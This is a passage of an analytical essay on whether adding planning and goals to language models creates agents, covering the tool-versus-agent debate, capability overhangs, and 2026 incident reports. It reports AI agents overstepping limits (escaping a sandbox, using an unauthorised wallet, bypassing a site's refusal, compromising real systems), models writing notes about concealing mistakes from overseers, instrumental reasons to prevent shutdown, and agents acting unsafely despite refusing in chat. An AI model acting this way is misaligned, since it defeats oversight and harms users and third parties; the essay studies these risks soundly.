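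These results support the rest of Herd's argument fairly well. Herd expected that giving a language model the ability to steer would bring fast gains with few resources, and acknowledged that training might be one way to do it. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero in about eight days on 512 chips. This training took less than 4% of the computing time DeepSeek had spent on the original model, and more than quadrupled the AIME score. AutoGPT, the kind of addition people had in mind in 2023, achieved nothing comparable.

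A fair objection is that this makes the claim unfalsifiable. If every kind of training that improves planning counts as adding a steering subsystem, then any progress in agents would confirm the claim. But the claim would still be false if agents had kept improving at the old rate through better text prediction alone. The faster growth in time horizons is evidence that they didn't, though only for the kinds of task that developers can check.

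Reinforcement learning soon took much more computing power. In July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI presented Grok 4 as having used about as much computing power for reinforcement learning as for learning to predict text. A developer can no longer get another gain of this size in a week with a few percent of the budget. The script that anyone could write in an afternoon did not produce the earlier gain.

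## Whether developers would hold back

The argument's fourth premise is that developers will add steering because it is so tempting. The number of people who would have to resist depends on the kind of steering. Anyone with some programming skill can write an agent script, so almost everyone would have to hold back. Only a few companies can train a leading model to plan, and they could at least try to agree to wait. The debate about whether anyone would wait began more than ten years before AutoGPT.

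### The case for tool AI

In 2012 the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, assumed that such an AI would be an agent pursuing a goal. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, objected in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) that it could be a tool instead. He was explaining why GiveWell didn't recommend the institute.

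Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which considers several routes, scores them by distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs that both first calculate the action A that would maximise some quantity P, given the data D. A tool then explains A and its likely results to the user, while an agent carries out A. If programmers can separate the two steps, they can always choose to build a tool.

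Google Maps has a steering subsystem by Herd's definition, because it searches for routes and scores them. Karnofsky was therefore asking developers to give up less than Herd's terms might suggest, since they could keep the planner as long as a person decided what to do with the plan.

Karnofsky thought people should picture AGI as a tool by default, since practically all software could run as one. Some people had told him that developers would build agents anyway to gain power and outrace their rivals. He replied that anyone so reckless was unlikely to use the Institute's theories of safe goals, so security measures were needed to keep people from launching unsafe agents. That is a good reply to the Institute, but he didn't deny that some people would build agents anyway.

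Karnofsky also described how a tool might gain autonomy gradually. If the tool needed more data, it could propose ways to collect it, and developers could drop particular human checks once the tool had proved reliable. He meant this only for data collection, but the same process could turn a tool into an agent without anyone deciding to build one.

Yudkowsky, who worked at the Institute, replied that most software already acts without asking. Computers reallocate their memory and cars adjust their fuel mix without anyone's approval. People notice the programs that make suggestions because those are the ones they deal with. A program consults a person only when the person's advice is worth the delay, and it usually isn't.

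Yudkowsky also doubted that a user could check a very capable tool's advice. A chess computer may choose a move by searching billions of positions, too many for a person to review. Someone who approves a plan produced this way is mostly trusting the machine, so keeping a person in charge of the second step may add less safety than it seems to.

### Why agents might win out

The writer Gwern Branwen developed the case against tool AIs in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). The economic half of the argument is that when most of a process speeds up, the slowest remaining part, often the person, limits the whole process.

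Suppose a program takes eight minutes to find the right dishwasher pump, and its owner takes two minutes to check the order. If the program becomes ten times faster, the total falls from 10 minutes to 2.8, and the check takes up 71% of that. However fast the program gets, the whole process can't become more than five times as fast unless the owner stops checking.

People can also become the weakest part in other ways. In "advanced chess", where humans and computers play as teams, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. According to Gwern, by about 2007 games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square.

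The other half of the argument is that an agent can look for the data it needs to learn, while a tool learns from whatever data it receives. Training data made up of a robot arm's random movements may not contain a single successful grip, because a grip takes a long sequence of precise movements. An arm that tries its best guess, observes the result and tries again can improve. AlphaGo similarly learned first from human games, then became superhuman by playing against itself.

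Gwern adds a short proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can choose only to report its answer, so it can match any tool, and it can do better wherever acting helps. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. It also leaves out any harm the agent does while learning, which is the main reason to prefer a tool. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

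In April 2023, soon after AutoGPT appeared, *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* revisited the debate between tool and agent AI. One reader replied that both sides had been fairly wrong, because early language models were far more general than supporters of tool AI had expected but also "extremely non-agentic". This surprised the reader, who had thought such general ability would require agency.

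Gwern's argument about learning has gained more support since then. Models such as R1-Zero and Kimi-Researcher improved greatly by attempting tasks and learning from the results. But they started from models trained to predict text, and this passive learning took them much further than one would expect from Gwern's argument.

### Christiano's overhang argument

In the same 2023 post where he called such agents unusually safe, Christiano argued that if developers were going to build agents eventually, it might be better for them to start early. Companies were then spending billions of dollars on training language models. If they spent only millions on turning those models into agents, and agents mattered a lot, an overhang of unused capability would build up.

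A made-up example shows why this could produce a jump. Suppose each year's new model doubles the length of task an agent built on it could complete, starting from one hour. If nobody builds an agent for five years, the first person to do so takes agents from nothing to 32-hour tasks at once. If people build agents every year, no step is larger than a doubling, and everyone can see the trend and prepare for the next step.

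Christiano guessed that speeding up AI by one day in 2023 through better agents would slow later progress by about half a day, because later developers would find fewer easy improvements. He was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9 days. Averaged over all kinds of progress, this later slowdown has to be zero, since speeding up everything by a day just makes it all happen a day earlier. But it should be larger in neglected areas, where spending can still grow quickly.

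Christiano also thought later days were worth more, because once AI systems are very powerful, researchers can study dangerous behaviour directly and governments take the problem more seriously. Suppose one day at that stage is worth w days in 2023. Speeding up agents by a day then loses one early day and gains half a late one, for a net value of 0.5w − 1. For technical research, he guessed that w was about 2, which makes the net value zero. For policy, he thought w was higher; a value of 4, for example, would give a net gain of one day. With w = 2, his range for the late time gained puts the net value between −1 and 0.8 days.

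The numbers are too uncertain for the calculation to show that speeding up agents was good, and Christiano didn't claim that it could. He was ambivalent about the overall effect and would have hesitated to speed up agents on purpose. He used the argument to defend publishing information about what agents could do, whereas Herd withheld some ideas for fear of advancing agents.

Early adoption prevents a jump in capability only if the early agents use most of what the models can do. Christiano himself observed that programs like AutoGPT seemed to have caught on before they worked, and that people had developed them several times independently. This is good evidence that developers are tempted to build agents, since people wanted them even when they were bad. But a popular agent that fails at most tasks leaves most of the models' abilities unused, so a better agent could still cause a jump.

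### Was there still an overhang in 2025?

Two years later, people still disagreed about how much capability was left to find. The forum post *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* argued that companies were moving on to new models faster than anyone could explore the existing ones. People discovered most of GPT-3's known abilities only after its release. The writer, who had studied open-source models at the AI company Conjecture, expected the same of newer models. Many safety plans call for a company to stop when tests show that a model has reached a certain level. If the tests miss much of what the model can do, it may pass that level long before anyone notices.

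One commenter replied that the overhang had probably shrunk or stayed the same since GPT-4, because reinforcement learning had brought out the abilities that were easiest to reach. Spending far more on computation for each task might produce results like those of models 6 to 12 months ahead, but it would be too expensive to be practical. Another argued that a new scaffold had little left to add, because Claude Opus 4 scored 67% on a programming benchmark with only a command line and 74% with a better scaffold.

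Others thought the gap was larger outside programming. One commenter pointed to tests in which models run a small business or use a web browser for days, and guessed that developers had put at least ten times as much work into Claude Code's scaffold as into the scaffolds for those tests. Anthropic had blamed a lack of scaffolding for many of the mistakes its model made when running a shop.

The sceptics then asked for a task that current models failed but could do with better scaffolding. The post's writer listed techniques, including better prompts and further training, and argued that people would know much more about using models in three years, even if nobody could name an example yet. That prediction is reasonable, but it doesn't show how large the overhang is. Another commenter suggested a better test, which is whether a model from a year earlier, used as well as possible, could match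 today's models.

Results from 2026 suggest that both sides were right about different tasks. METR found no significant advantage for commercial scaffolds on software tasks, which companies had already trained their models on heavily. But on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, two memory settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public set. The overhang was therefore real, but using it required no new invention because both settings were already available to customers.

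### The agents people chose to use

The clearest evidence in 2026 about whether developers would be tempted to build such systems came from OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, built the prototype in an hour, according to Roytburg's *Who is OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger?* (2026). He said he "was annoyed that it didn't exist" and so "just prompted it into existence". The agent is always on, takes requests through apps such as WhatsApp, and can manage email and control a web browser.

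By early February, more than 145,000 people had starred the project on GitHub, the site that hosts its code, and it had drawn 2 million visitors in its busiest week. Neither figure gives the number of users, because people can star or visit a project without installing it. Still, people were keen to try the program even though experts had warned that such agents made too many mistakes and were vulnerable to malware.

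OpenAI hired Steinberger that month. Meta had also been in talks with him, and Engadget's *OpenAI has hired the developer behind AI agent OpenClaw* relays a report that the main attraction was the project's popularity rather than its code. This makes sense if the code took an hour to prototype, and it supports the premise that building an agent takes little work once a capable model exists.

In China, OpenClaw's lobster logo gave rise to a craze for "raising lobsters", and even grandmothers installed the software. Capelouto (2026) reports in *OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China* that the craze had faded by September, largely because the software was hard to use and the model calls were expensive. The United States now has more copies running than China does. Chinese users lost interest mainly for these practical reasons, not because they decided the agent was too dangerous.

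Large companies could remove much of the inconvenience. Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, on 8 September. ClawBeat's *Meta's AI agent Muse draws 500,000 users in a week* (2026), a summary of a report in The Decoder, reports over 500,000 users and two million prompts in the first week, or about four prompts per user. Some of Muse's files closely resembled OpenClaw's, including one that defines the agent's personality. Nat Friedman, who leads Meta's AI lab, acknowledged the influence and called OpenClaw's design elements "exactly right".

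More than 250,000 people used Muse each day, reportedly a stronger start than ChatGPT's mobile app had. ClawBeat adds that OpenAI was reportedly planning its own personal assistant. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written in February that Steinberger was joining "to drive the next generation of personal agents", according to Engadget.

All this is strong evidence that people want AI that acts for them, but weaker evidence about steering subsystems in Herd's narrow sense. Developers found OpenClaw as a whole irresistible, but its appeal seems to have been that it had access to people's accounts and was always running. A capable model can also do the planning without a separate planner.

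### A release that OpenAI delayed

Companies sometimes hold back. In February 2019, OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but released only a much smaller version. It was concerned that people would use the full model to do things like produce misleading news or impersonate others online. OpenAI then released larger versions in stages, and the full model in November 2019.

OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2 shows that a company may put off a release for safety reasons. But the delay lasted nine months, and GPT-2 only produced text, so OpenAI wasn't giving up an agent. The company introduced the much larger GPT-3 in 2020.

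Developers would find it easier to hold back on agents when the danger would also put off customers. Someone who asks an agent to order a pump doesn't want it to cancel their other orders to free up money, so caution also serves the developer's commercial interest. Holding back would be harder with an agent that does exactly what customers want but poses a risk to everyone else.

### An AI designed without goals

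Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has proposed a more thorough kind of restraint. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without acting in it. The system has a world model, which generates theories to explain the data, and a second part that answers questions from those theories. Both express uncertainty as probabilities, so if several theories fit the data, the answer should reflect all of them.

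A Scientist AI would do less than Karnofsky's tool AI. Google Maps, his example of a tool, searches for the route that scores best, while a Scientist AI would only estimate how likely a statement is to be true. Of the parts in Max H's design, it keeps the world modeler and leaves out the evaluation function, the pruning heuristic and the code that joins them.

Even if developers left out the planning and goal-selection modules, someone else could add them. A user could ask the model which of ten actions is most likely to produce a certain result, have a script carry out the answer, and repeat. As with Yudkowsky's planner, only a little outside code separates a system without these modules from one with them.

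Bengio and colleagues answer this partly by proposing a use for the Scientist AI even if others build agents. It could serve as a guardrail by estimating the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm. The software would block the action if that probability exceeded a set limit. Because the Scientist AI has no goals of its own, it should have no reason to help the agent get a harmful action approved. A guardrail also addresses Gwern's economic argument, since a program can check an action much faster than a person.

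The limit has to be very strict for agents that take many actions. If each action may carry a risk of up to one in a thousand, an agent that takes a thousand actions at that limit has a 63% chance of causing harm at least once (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, if the risks are independent). The guardrail also protects people only from agents whose operators choose to install it, and someone with a copy of the Scientist AI can still build an agent around it. The proposal gives careful developers an alternative, but stopping careless ones would require controlling access to the most capable models.

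### Whether early adoption prevented a jump

The fourth premise has held up well, because developers added agency at almost every opportunity. The temptation didn't depend on large gains, since people adopted AutoGPT when it was barely better than plain GPT-4. Restraint is easier for the few companies that control a leading model than for people writing scripts, but OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 only delayed the model's release.

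If Christiano's argument is right, such early adoption should have made progress smoother. The record is broadly consistent with this. The time horizons METR measures have grown extremely fast since March 2025, but through a long series of models. No new script suddenly turned a weak agent into one that could work for days. However, we can't observe what would have happened if people had waited, and early agents may have been too weak to use up much of the overhang.

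The most abrupt gains came from reinforcement learning instead, as with DeepSeek's R1-Zero. One commenter in the 2025 dispute took the rise of reasoning models as evidence that there had been an overhang in training. Christiano had expected this kind of training to make little difference, and years of experiments with agent scripts had not reduced the overhang.

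## What new risks appear when a model is given goals and plans

The argument's fifth premise is that combining a model with goals and plans creates risks that the parts did not carry separately. The system might adopt a harmful subgoal, or its search might find a plan that nobody foresaw. Its safety training might apply to conversation but not to action. Someone might also add a capability after the model had passed its tests. In 2026 AI companies began to publish accounts of what their agents had done on real computer systems, so the evidence is no longer limited to laboratory scenarios.

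### Harmful subgoals

Herd's example of a harmful subgoal was "prevent human interference". An agent can't finish a task if someone stops it, which gives agents with many different goals a reason to keep people from interfering. AI safety researchers call this pattern instrumental convergence.

Suppose an agent completes 90% of its tasks if nobody interrupts, and its owner stops it on 20% of them. It then completes 72%. A plan that made interruption impossible would bring the completion rate back to 90%, so a planner that counts only completed tasks will rank that plan higher. The plan loses this advantage if the score also accounts for the owner's wish to stop, or if preventing interruption lowers the completion rate by more than 18 points. It also has no advantage on tasks too short for anyone to step in, which is one reason longer time horizons increase this risk.

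In the clearest recent case, a model got around a technical restriction. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* quotes OpenAI's account of an unreleased model designed to work by itself for very long periods. In one internal test, the model found a faster way to train a small language model. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the benchmark's instructions were to submit them publicly on GitHub. To follow the benchmark's instructions, the model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to keep it off the public internet, and then submitted the result. Earlier models had tried the same step and given up.

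The goal was harmless, and the model adopted a harmful subgoal only because a restriction blocked its way to that goal. OpenAI paused access to the model, wrote new tests based on the behavior it had seen, strengthened the safeguards, and then let staff use the model again under monitoring.

*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports a similar incident in June, when a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family needed to make a payment to complete a test task and used a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it. In its written reasoning, the model considered whether it had permission, then concluded that the funds were "effectively abandoned".

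The closest reported behaviour to Herd's example is in Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026). During training, GPT-5.6 Sol left itself many notes about concealing mistakes from the person overseeing it. An unreleased version of OpenAI's Astra model wrote notes 27 times telling itself not to be subservient to people. Neither model tried to stop a person from intervening. The Astra notes resemble the prompts that people post online to make chatbots drop their rules, so the model may have been imitating text it had seen. The notes about concealment are harder to explain as imitation because they served a purpose in the task.

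### Plans that nobody foresaw

A planner picks the plan with the highest score, and scores contain errors. Suppose it compares n plans that are all equally good, with true value v. The evaluator gives plan i the score

sᵢ = v + σεᵢ

where σ is the typical size of an error and the εᵢ are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The planner ends up with the plan that had the luckiest error. On average, the winner's score overstates its value by σ × E[max(ε₁, …, εₙ)], which grows with the number of plans:

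| Plans compared | Average overstatement |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5σ |
| 100 | 2.5σ |
| 1,000 | 3.2σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9σ |

An evaluator will overestimate a plan's chance of success by more than 3.1 standard deviations only about once in 1,000 plans, but a planner that compares 1,000 plans will typically include one such error. If every plan for replacing the dishwasher pump has a 50% chance of working and the evaluator's errors have a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, the highest-scoring of 1,000 plans will appear to have about an 82% chance.

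This kind of error leads to disappointment, but it doesn't make search harmful. If the plans' true values vary as much as the errors do, half of the winner's apparent lead is real. The best-scoring of 1,000 plans looks 4.6σ better than the average plan and is actually about 2.3σ better, so more search still finds better plans. Developers can also reduce the error by scoring each plan several times and averaging the results. Averaging 100 independent ratings cuts σ to a tenth.

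The result is different when the evaluator omits something important. Suppose an agent scores pumps by price and delivery date, and the score doesn't include whether a pump is genuine. One listing in 100 is a counterfeit that leaks, and every counterfeit is cheaper and arrives sooner than any genuine pump. An agent that looks at 10 listings has about a 10% chance of finding a counterfeit and buying it (1 − 0.99¹⁰). An agent that looks at 1,000 is almost certain to buy one. More search therefore makes the owner worse off, and a hundred ratings don't help because none of them include whether the pump is genuine.

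Max H's design would have this problem whenever a stronger world modeler or planner led to plans that the evaluation function's makers had never considered. The function could work well for years on ordinary plans and still fail on the first unusual one.

Training also selects for high scores, so it can produce the same effect even when the finished system does no search. Forlini quotes Yoshua Bengio on OpenAI agents that broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July. Bengio saw reason to believe that earlier training had rewarded successful cheating: "When the scoring program does not see the cheating, it pays out anyway". Each reward makes further cheating more likely.

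An OpenAI report describes a case that fits this explanation. An internal model was researching hospital beds when a government website refused its request. The model got around the restriction and downloaded 24 years of data, though its reasoning included repeated doubts about whether this was ethical. The automated grader for the task didn't consistently flag the problem and marked some of the responses correct. A grader that checks only the numbers doesn't reward a model for stopping at the refusal.

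The omission can be small, as in a milder case where a model solved a question by running code but its instructions also required a web citation. It uploaded a file and cited that, which OpenAI says has happened several times. The instructions apparently didn't restrict where the cited page came from.

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on a wiki for German software developers, which OpenAI's agents had been using as a message board. The wiki had previously received about 20 edits in ten years. The people who designed the agents' tasks probably hadn't thought to forbid using the wiki this way, and a list of forbidden actions can cover only what its authors think of.

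### Refusing in conversation but not in action

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests and mostly check this by reading the replies. In an agent loop, the model can also call tools, and the training may not carry over to those calls.

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested whether five open-weight models that refuse harmful requests in chat still act safely when given tools. They wrote 384 harmful requests involving finance, healthcare, education and law, each with a chat version and a version in which the model had tools, such as one for changing a student's grade. Fixed rules flagged unsafe tool calls, such as those that requested protected patient data or lacked a required approval. In chat, each model refused between 44% and 76% of the requests. With tools, each model made an unsafe call on between 10% and 52% of the requests it had refused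 in chat.

Command R, the model with the 10% figure, called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. A safety reminder in the prompt helped some models much more than others, cutting the failure rate from 25% to 3% for Google's Gemma 3 and from 63% to 39% for Alibaba's Qwen3.

Gupta and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the networks. They identified a direction in each model's internal activity that was associated with refusing, as engineers do for activation steering. In four of the five models, activity along this direction was weaker when the prompt included tools. Restoring it to its level in chat prevented 13% to 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, but mostly by making the model stop using tools. The weaker activity therefore explains only part of the failure.

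This experiment gave the models tools but no planner, memory or explicit goal, so the gap it found isn't strictly a risk of adding a steering subsystem. The tool versions also named specific tools, which makes them slightly different requests. And some of the gap may be inconsistency, since a model that refuses a request once may not refuse it again, even in chat.

Larger models can fail in the same way. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, ran six leading models through 17,420 trials with simulated tools. In some trials, a model refused in words while its tool calls carried out the forbidden action. In one, the model replied that it had to follow data protection rules but requested the protected clinical data anyway. Even when the prompt told the models to check that every action was authorised, this happened in 219 of the trials with harmful requests, or roughly 5%. Software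 that blocked forbidden calls reduced leaks of personal data, but the models attempted such calls just as often.

There is also some evidence that the gap can survive safety training. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, cites a finding by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) that training on human feedback failed to prevent misbehaviour when a model moved from chat to agentic tasks. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* describes a similar result, in which such training made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not as an agent. This shows that chat-style training can leave a problem that chat tests miss, but because the model was already misaligned before that training, it doesn't show that ordinary models have such a problem.

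One remedy is to train models on safe actions as well as safe replies. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) did this with simulated tools, and the models kept 84% of the safety gains after further training to be more helpful. But *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) found that agents which imitated safe and unsafe teachers about equally well on the training tasks had considerably more trouble imitating the safe one on new tasks. The paper's explanation is that what counts as safe depends on the task in complicated ways. An agent that has learned to ask before spending money on pumps may not have learned to ask before deleting email.

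Safety tests that open with a harmful request, as many do, may also overstate how dangerous an agent is in a long working session. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents handled harmful requests more safely after a few ordinary tasks than at the start of a session.

### Testing a model without its scaffold

Suppose a company finds that its model usually fails at a dangerous 20-step task, and releases the model on that basis. Anyone who then added a good memory and a checker, like those in the earlier hypothetical example, would have a much more capable system that the company never tested.

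OpenAI's long-running model shows that longer tasks alone can have this effect. The company said its existing evaluations had missed the unwanted behaviour, which appeared only when staff began using the model. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* warns that short benchmarks may miss how a model behaves when it has long-term goals, tools and conflicting instructions, and the model that left its sandbox had all three.

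Gringras ran the largest direct test of whether a bare model's safety scores still hold inside a scaffold, with 60,112 scored evaluations of six models. Each model answered the same questions directly and in three scaffolds. The first was a ReAct loop with a calculator, a text search and a notepad. In the second, another copy of the model criticised the answer, and the original copy could revise it once. The third, map-reduce, split each question into smaller ones, answered those in separate calls, and combined the results. Map-reduce is the closest of the three to Herd's strongest kind of steering because it breaks a task into parts.

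The table gives the percentage of safe answers when each model answered directly, and the change in percentage points with each scaffold:

| Model | Direct | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2 | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4 | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6 | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Llama 4 | 67.0 | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2 | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
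| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9 | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| All models | 75.9 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

Overall, the ReAct and critic scaffolds stayed within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance as too small to matter. Map-reduce lowered the score by 7.3 points, but this doesn't mean that splitting up a task made the models less well-intentioned. Most of the questions were multiple choice, and map-reduce usually dropped the answer options when it split them into smaller questions. When Gringras restored the options for 200 questions, four models recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss and Llama 4 recovered none, so the missing options probably explain much of the drop but not all of it.

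The averages also hide large differences. On questions that tested for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, map-reduce lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. The critic made models more careful, which wasn't always useful. On questions about bias, they became slightly better at saying when a passage didn't contain the answer, but when it did, their accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9%.

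These results are good evidence against the idea that any scaffold makes a model unsafe, but much weaker evidence about the dangers of agents. The tests measured bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and the refusal of harmless requests, but not whether a model would seize resources, deceive its operators or resist being shut down. The models answered single questions, and only about a quarter of the ReAct runs used a tool. Gringras concludes that developers need to test each model in each configuration, which is sensible but hard when users keep writing new scaffolds.

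Researchers usually have to invent situations to study worse behaviour. Anthropic says its earlier work on "agentic misalignment" found leading models taking harmful actions in scenarios involving blackmail, corporate espionage and murder. It has since reported substantial progress on the blackmail tests. In follow-up work, it runs models through simulated settings where an agent's failure would plausibly do harm. These simulations can show that a model is capable of an action. But researchers choose scenarios where they expect trouble, so the share that end badly doesn't measure how often trouble occurs in normal use.

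A common objection is that models may recognise such scenarios as fiction and play along, but a model that behaves badly only when it believes nothing is real can still do damage if it is wrong. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* describes cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. The company found four such incidents, one of which had gone unnoticed from January to August. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the models treated real systems as part of the exercise.

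The same incidents show that leaving safeguards out of a test can also exaggerate the danger. Anthropic had switched off its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do, and said the safeguards would have blocked the behaviour. Testing a model on its own omits both the scaffold that might make it more dangerous and the monitoring that might stop it.

Some failures will appear only after release, whatever the company tests. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models to read users' responses and find out when another model did something wrong. This catches problems that no one thought to test for, though only after they have happened.

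### Reliability failures or the pursuit of goals

A sceptic could reply that these are ordinary reliability failures, in which the agents misread instructions, forgot them or received bad ones, and that talk of harmful subgoals adds nothing to the explanation.

Some cases fit that reply well. In February, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked OpenClaw to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for approval. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that this had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Yue's real inbox was much larger, and the instruction to wait apparently dropped out when the software condensed the history. The agent began deleting emails and kept going when Yue used a phone to tell it to stop, so Yue had to run to the computer. The agent had apparently lost a rule, as a shopping agent might lose the price limit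 for a pump, and nothing in the account suggests that it had planned to resist interference.

In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false murder tip. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and one page had a form for tips about an unsolved homicide. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that its instructions "did not rule out form submissions". The model filled in the form because its task was to do things on web pages, and the tip advanced no larger plan.

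The wallet and hospital data cases are harder to explain as forgetting a limit, because in both the model's reasoning included the question of whether the action was acceptable. The concealment notes don't look like forgetfulness either.

An experiment based on the idea behind the mouse and the cheese could separate the two explanations. An agent that oversteps by mistake should do so about equally often whether or not overstepping helps with the task. An agent that oversteps to reach its goal should do so mainly when a restriction blocks it, and should stop overstepping when the experimenter provides a permitted route. SmarterArticles cites an October study by researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon in which agents exceeded the authority their users had given them in 19.2% of test runs. That rate is high, but it doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

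The incident reports suggest steering, since the restriction usually blocked the model's task. But they are a biased sample, because people are more likely to notice and report a stolen payment than a pointless error. Most of the 19 incidents OpenAI had disclosed by mid-October came to light months after they happened, and its reporting framework is voluntary. The reports can therefore show that such incidents happen, but not how often.

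The two explanations are also more similar than they first appear. In most of these cases, the agent pursued its assigned task but gave too little weight to the limits, and it showed no sign of a hidden goal. A user might reasonably call that unreliable, but it is also the problem that the counterfeit pumps illustrate: a system searches well for something that its evaluator has described incompletely.

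As models improve, forgetting and misreading should become rarer, but getting past restrictions may become more common, because a more persistent and capable model can succeed where its predecessors gave up, as OpenAI's long-running model did. OpenAI responded in part by training that model to remember instructions better. Mowshowitz doubts that forgetting was the main problem and thinks the assigned goal was overriding the instructions. A better memory for instructions would probably have saved Yue's email, but it would have done little for the owner of the wallet, since the model had already considered whether it had permission.

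## Whether a separate steering part is easier to align

Herd warned about added steering but also saw a possible benefit for alignment, which means making a system's goals match what people intend. If one part directs the whole system, people can concentrate on aligning that part. Herd thought this would be "somewhat simpler" than aligning everything the part steers.

In an agent like BabyAGI, the goal is a piece of text. The dishwasher's owner can write that the machine should work by Friday, that the pump must cost less than $80, and that the agent must stop whenever the owner tells it to. The last instruction is an example of corrigibility, which means letting people correct the agent or switch it off. Herd wanted corrigibility to be the agent's top-level goal. If a goal turned out to be wrong, someone could fix it by editing a sentence, without retraining the model.

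For systems that learn mainly from reward, Herd liked a plan by Byrnes that works on the critic. Developers first get the system to "think" about something they want it to value, such as human flourishing, and note which of its internal features become active. They then strengthen the connections from those features to the critic. In a simplified version, the critic computes

V = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

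where each z is the activity of one feature and each w is the weight the critic gives it. If features 12 and 40 respond to flourishing, the developers raise w₁₂ and w₄₀. The system then gives a higher score to any plan whose predicted result activates those two features, while its knowledge and its search stay the same.

Herd thought either approach would produce only a loose, "mediocre" match with human values, and left open whether that would be good enough. For example, the features that respond to flourishing might also respond to an advertisement full of happy families, and a strong search would find such shortcuts. Byrnes's plan also needs a critic that helps choose actions. R1-Zero learned without one, and the plain agent loop doesn't have one. In agents like these, developers would have no critic to adjust and could only hope to align them through goals written in words.

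### The case for agents that people can read

Christiano thought that of two equally capable systems, the one that relied more on its scaffold and less on its model would be safer. Suppose one system finds and orders the pump in a single opaque step, and another takes forty simpler steps and writes down each result in English. People can read the second system's results and interrupt it at any of the forty steps. Its model can also be weaker, and Christiano thought that simpler models were less likely to deceive their developers. Each step would seem sensible to a person, so the system would tend to avoid plans that people find unacceptable.

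The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini made a longer case in 2023, starting from what goes wrong when developers train a system on rewards. Sometimes developers reward the wrong thing. In one experiment, researchers wanted a program to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. The program learned to turn the red brick upside down instead. Even when the reward is right, a program can learn the wrong goal from it. Another program learned to open chests in a setting with many chests and few keys. When researchers made keys plentiful and chests scarce, it gathered keys it had no use for.

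Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that a language agent avoids both problems. Someone can tell it to stack the bricks or open the chests, and its language model encodes enough about keys for the agent to treat them as a means of opening chests. People can also read the agent's goals and plans in its memory.

They illustrate how much this might help with the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's estimates of the risk that people lose control of AGI. Each probability below assumes that someone builds AGI and that the statements in the rows above it are true.

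| Claim | Carlsmith | Large reductions | Smaller reductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI that doesn't seek power is much harder to build than AGI that might | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| Some systems meet situations that lead them to seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| They go on to disempower humanity permanently | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| All four | 10% | 0.05% | 1.9% |

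The two versions cut the risk by factors of about 200 and 5, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini themselves judge the factor to be about 10. All the reductions depend heavily on the assumption that a language agent pursues the goal people give it in words. If that assumption is wrong, the first three estimates all rise.

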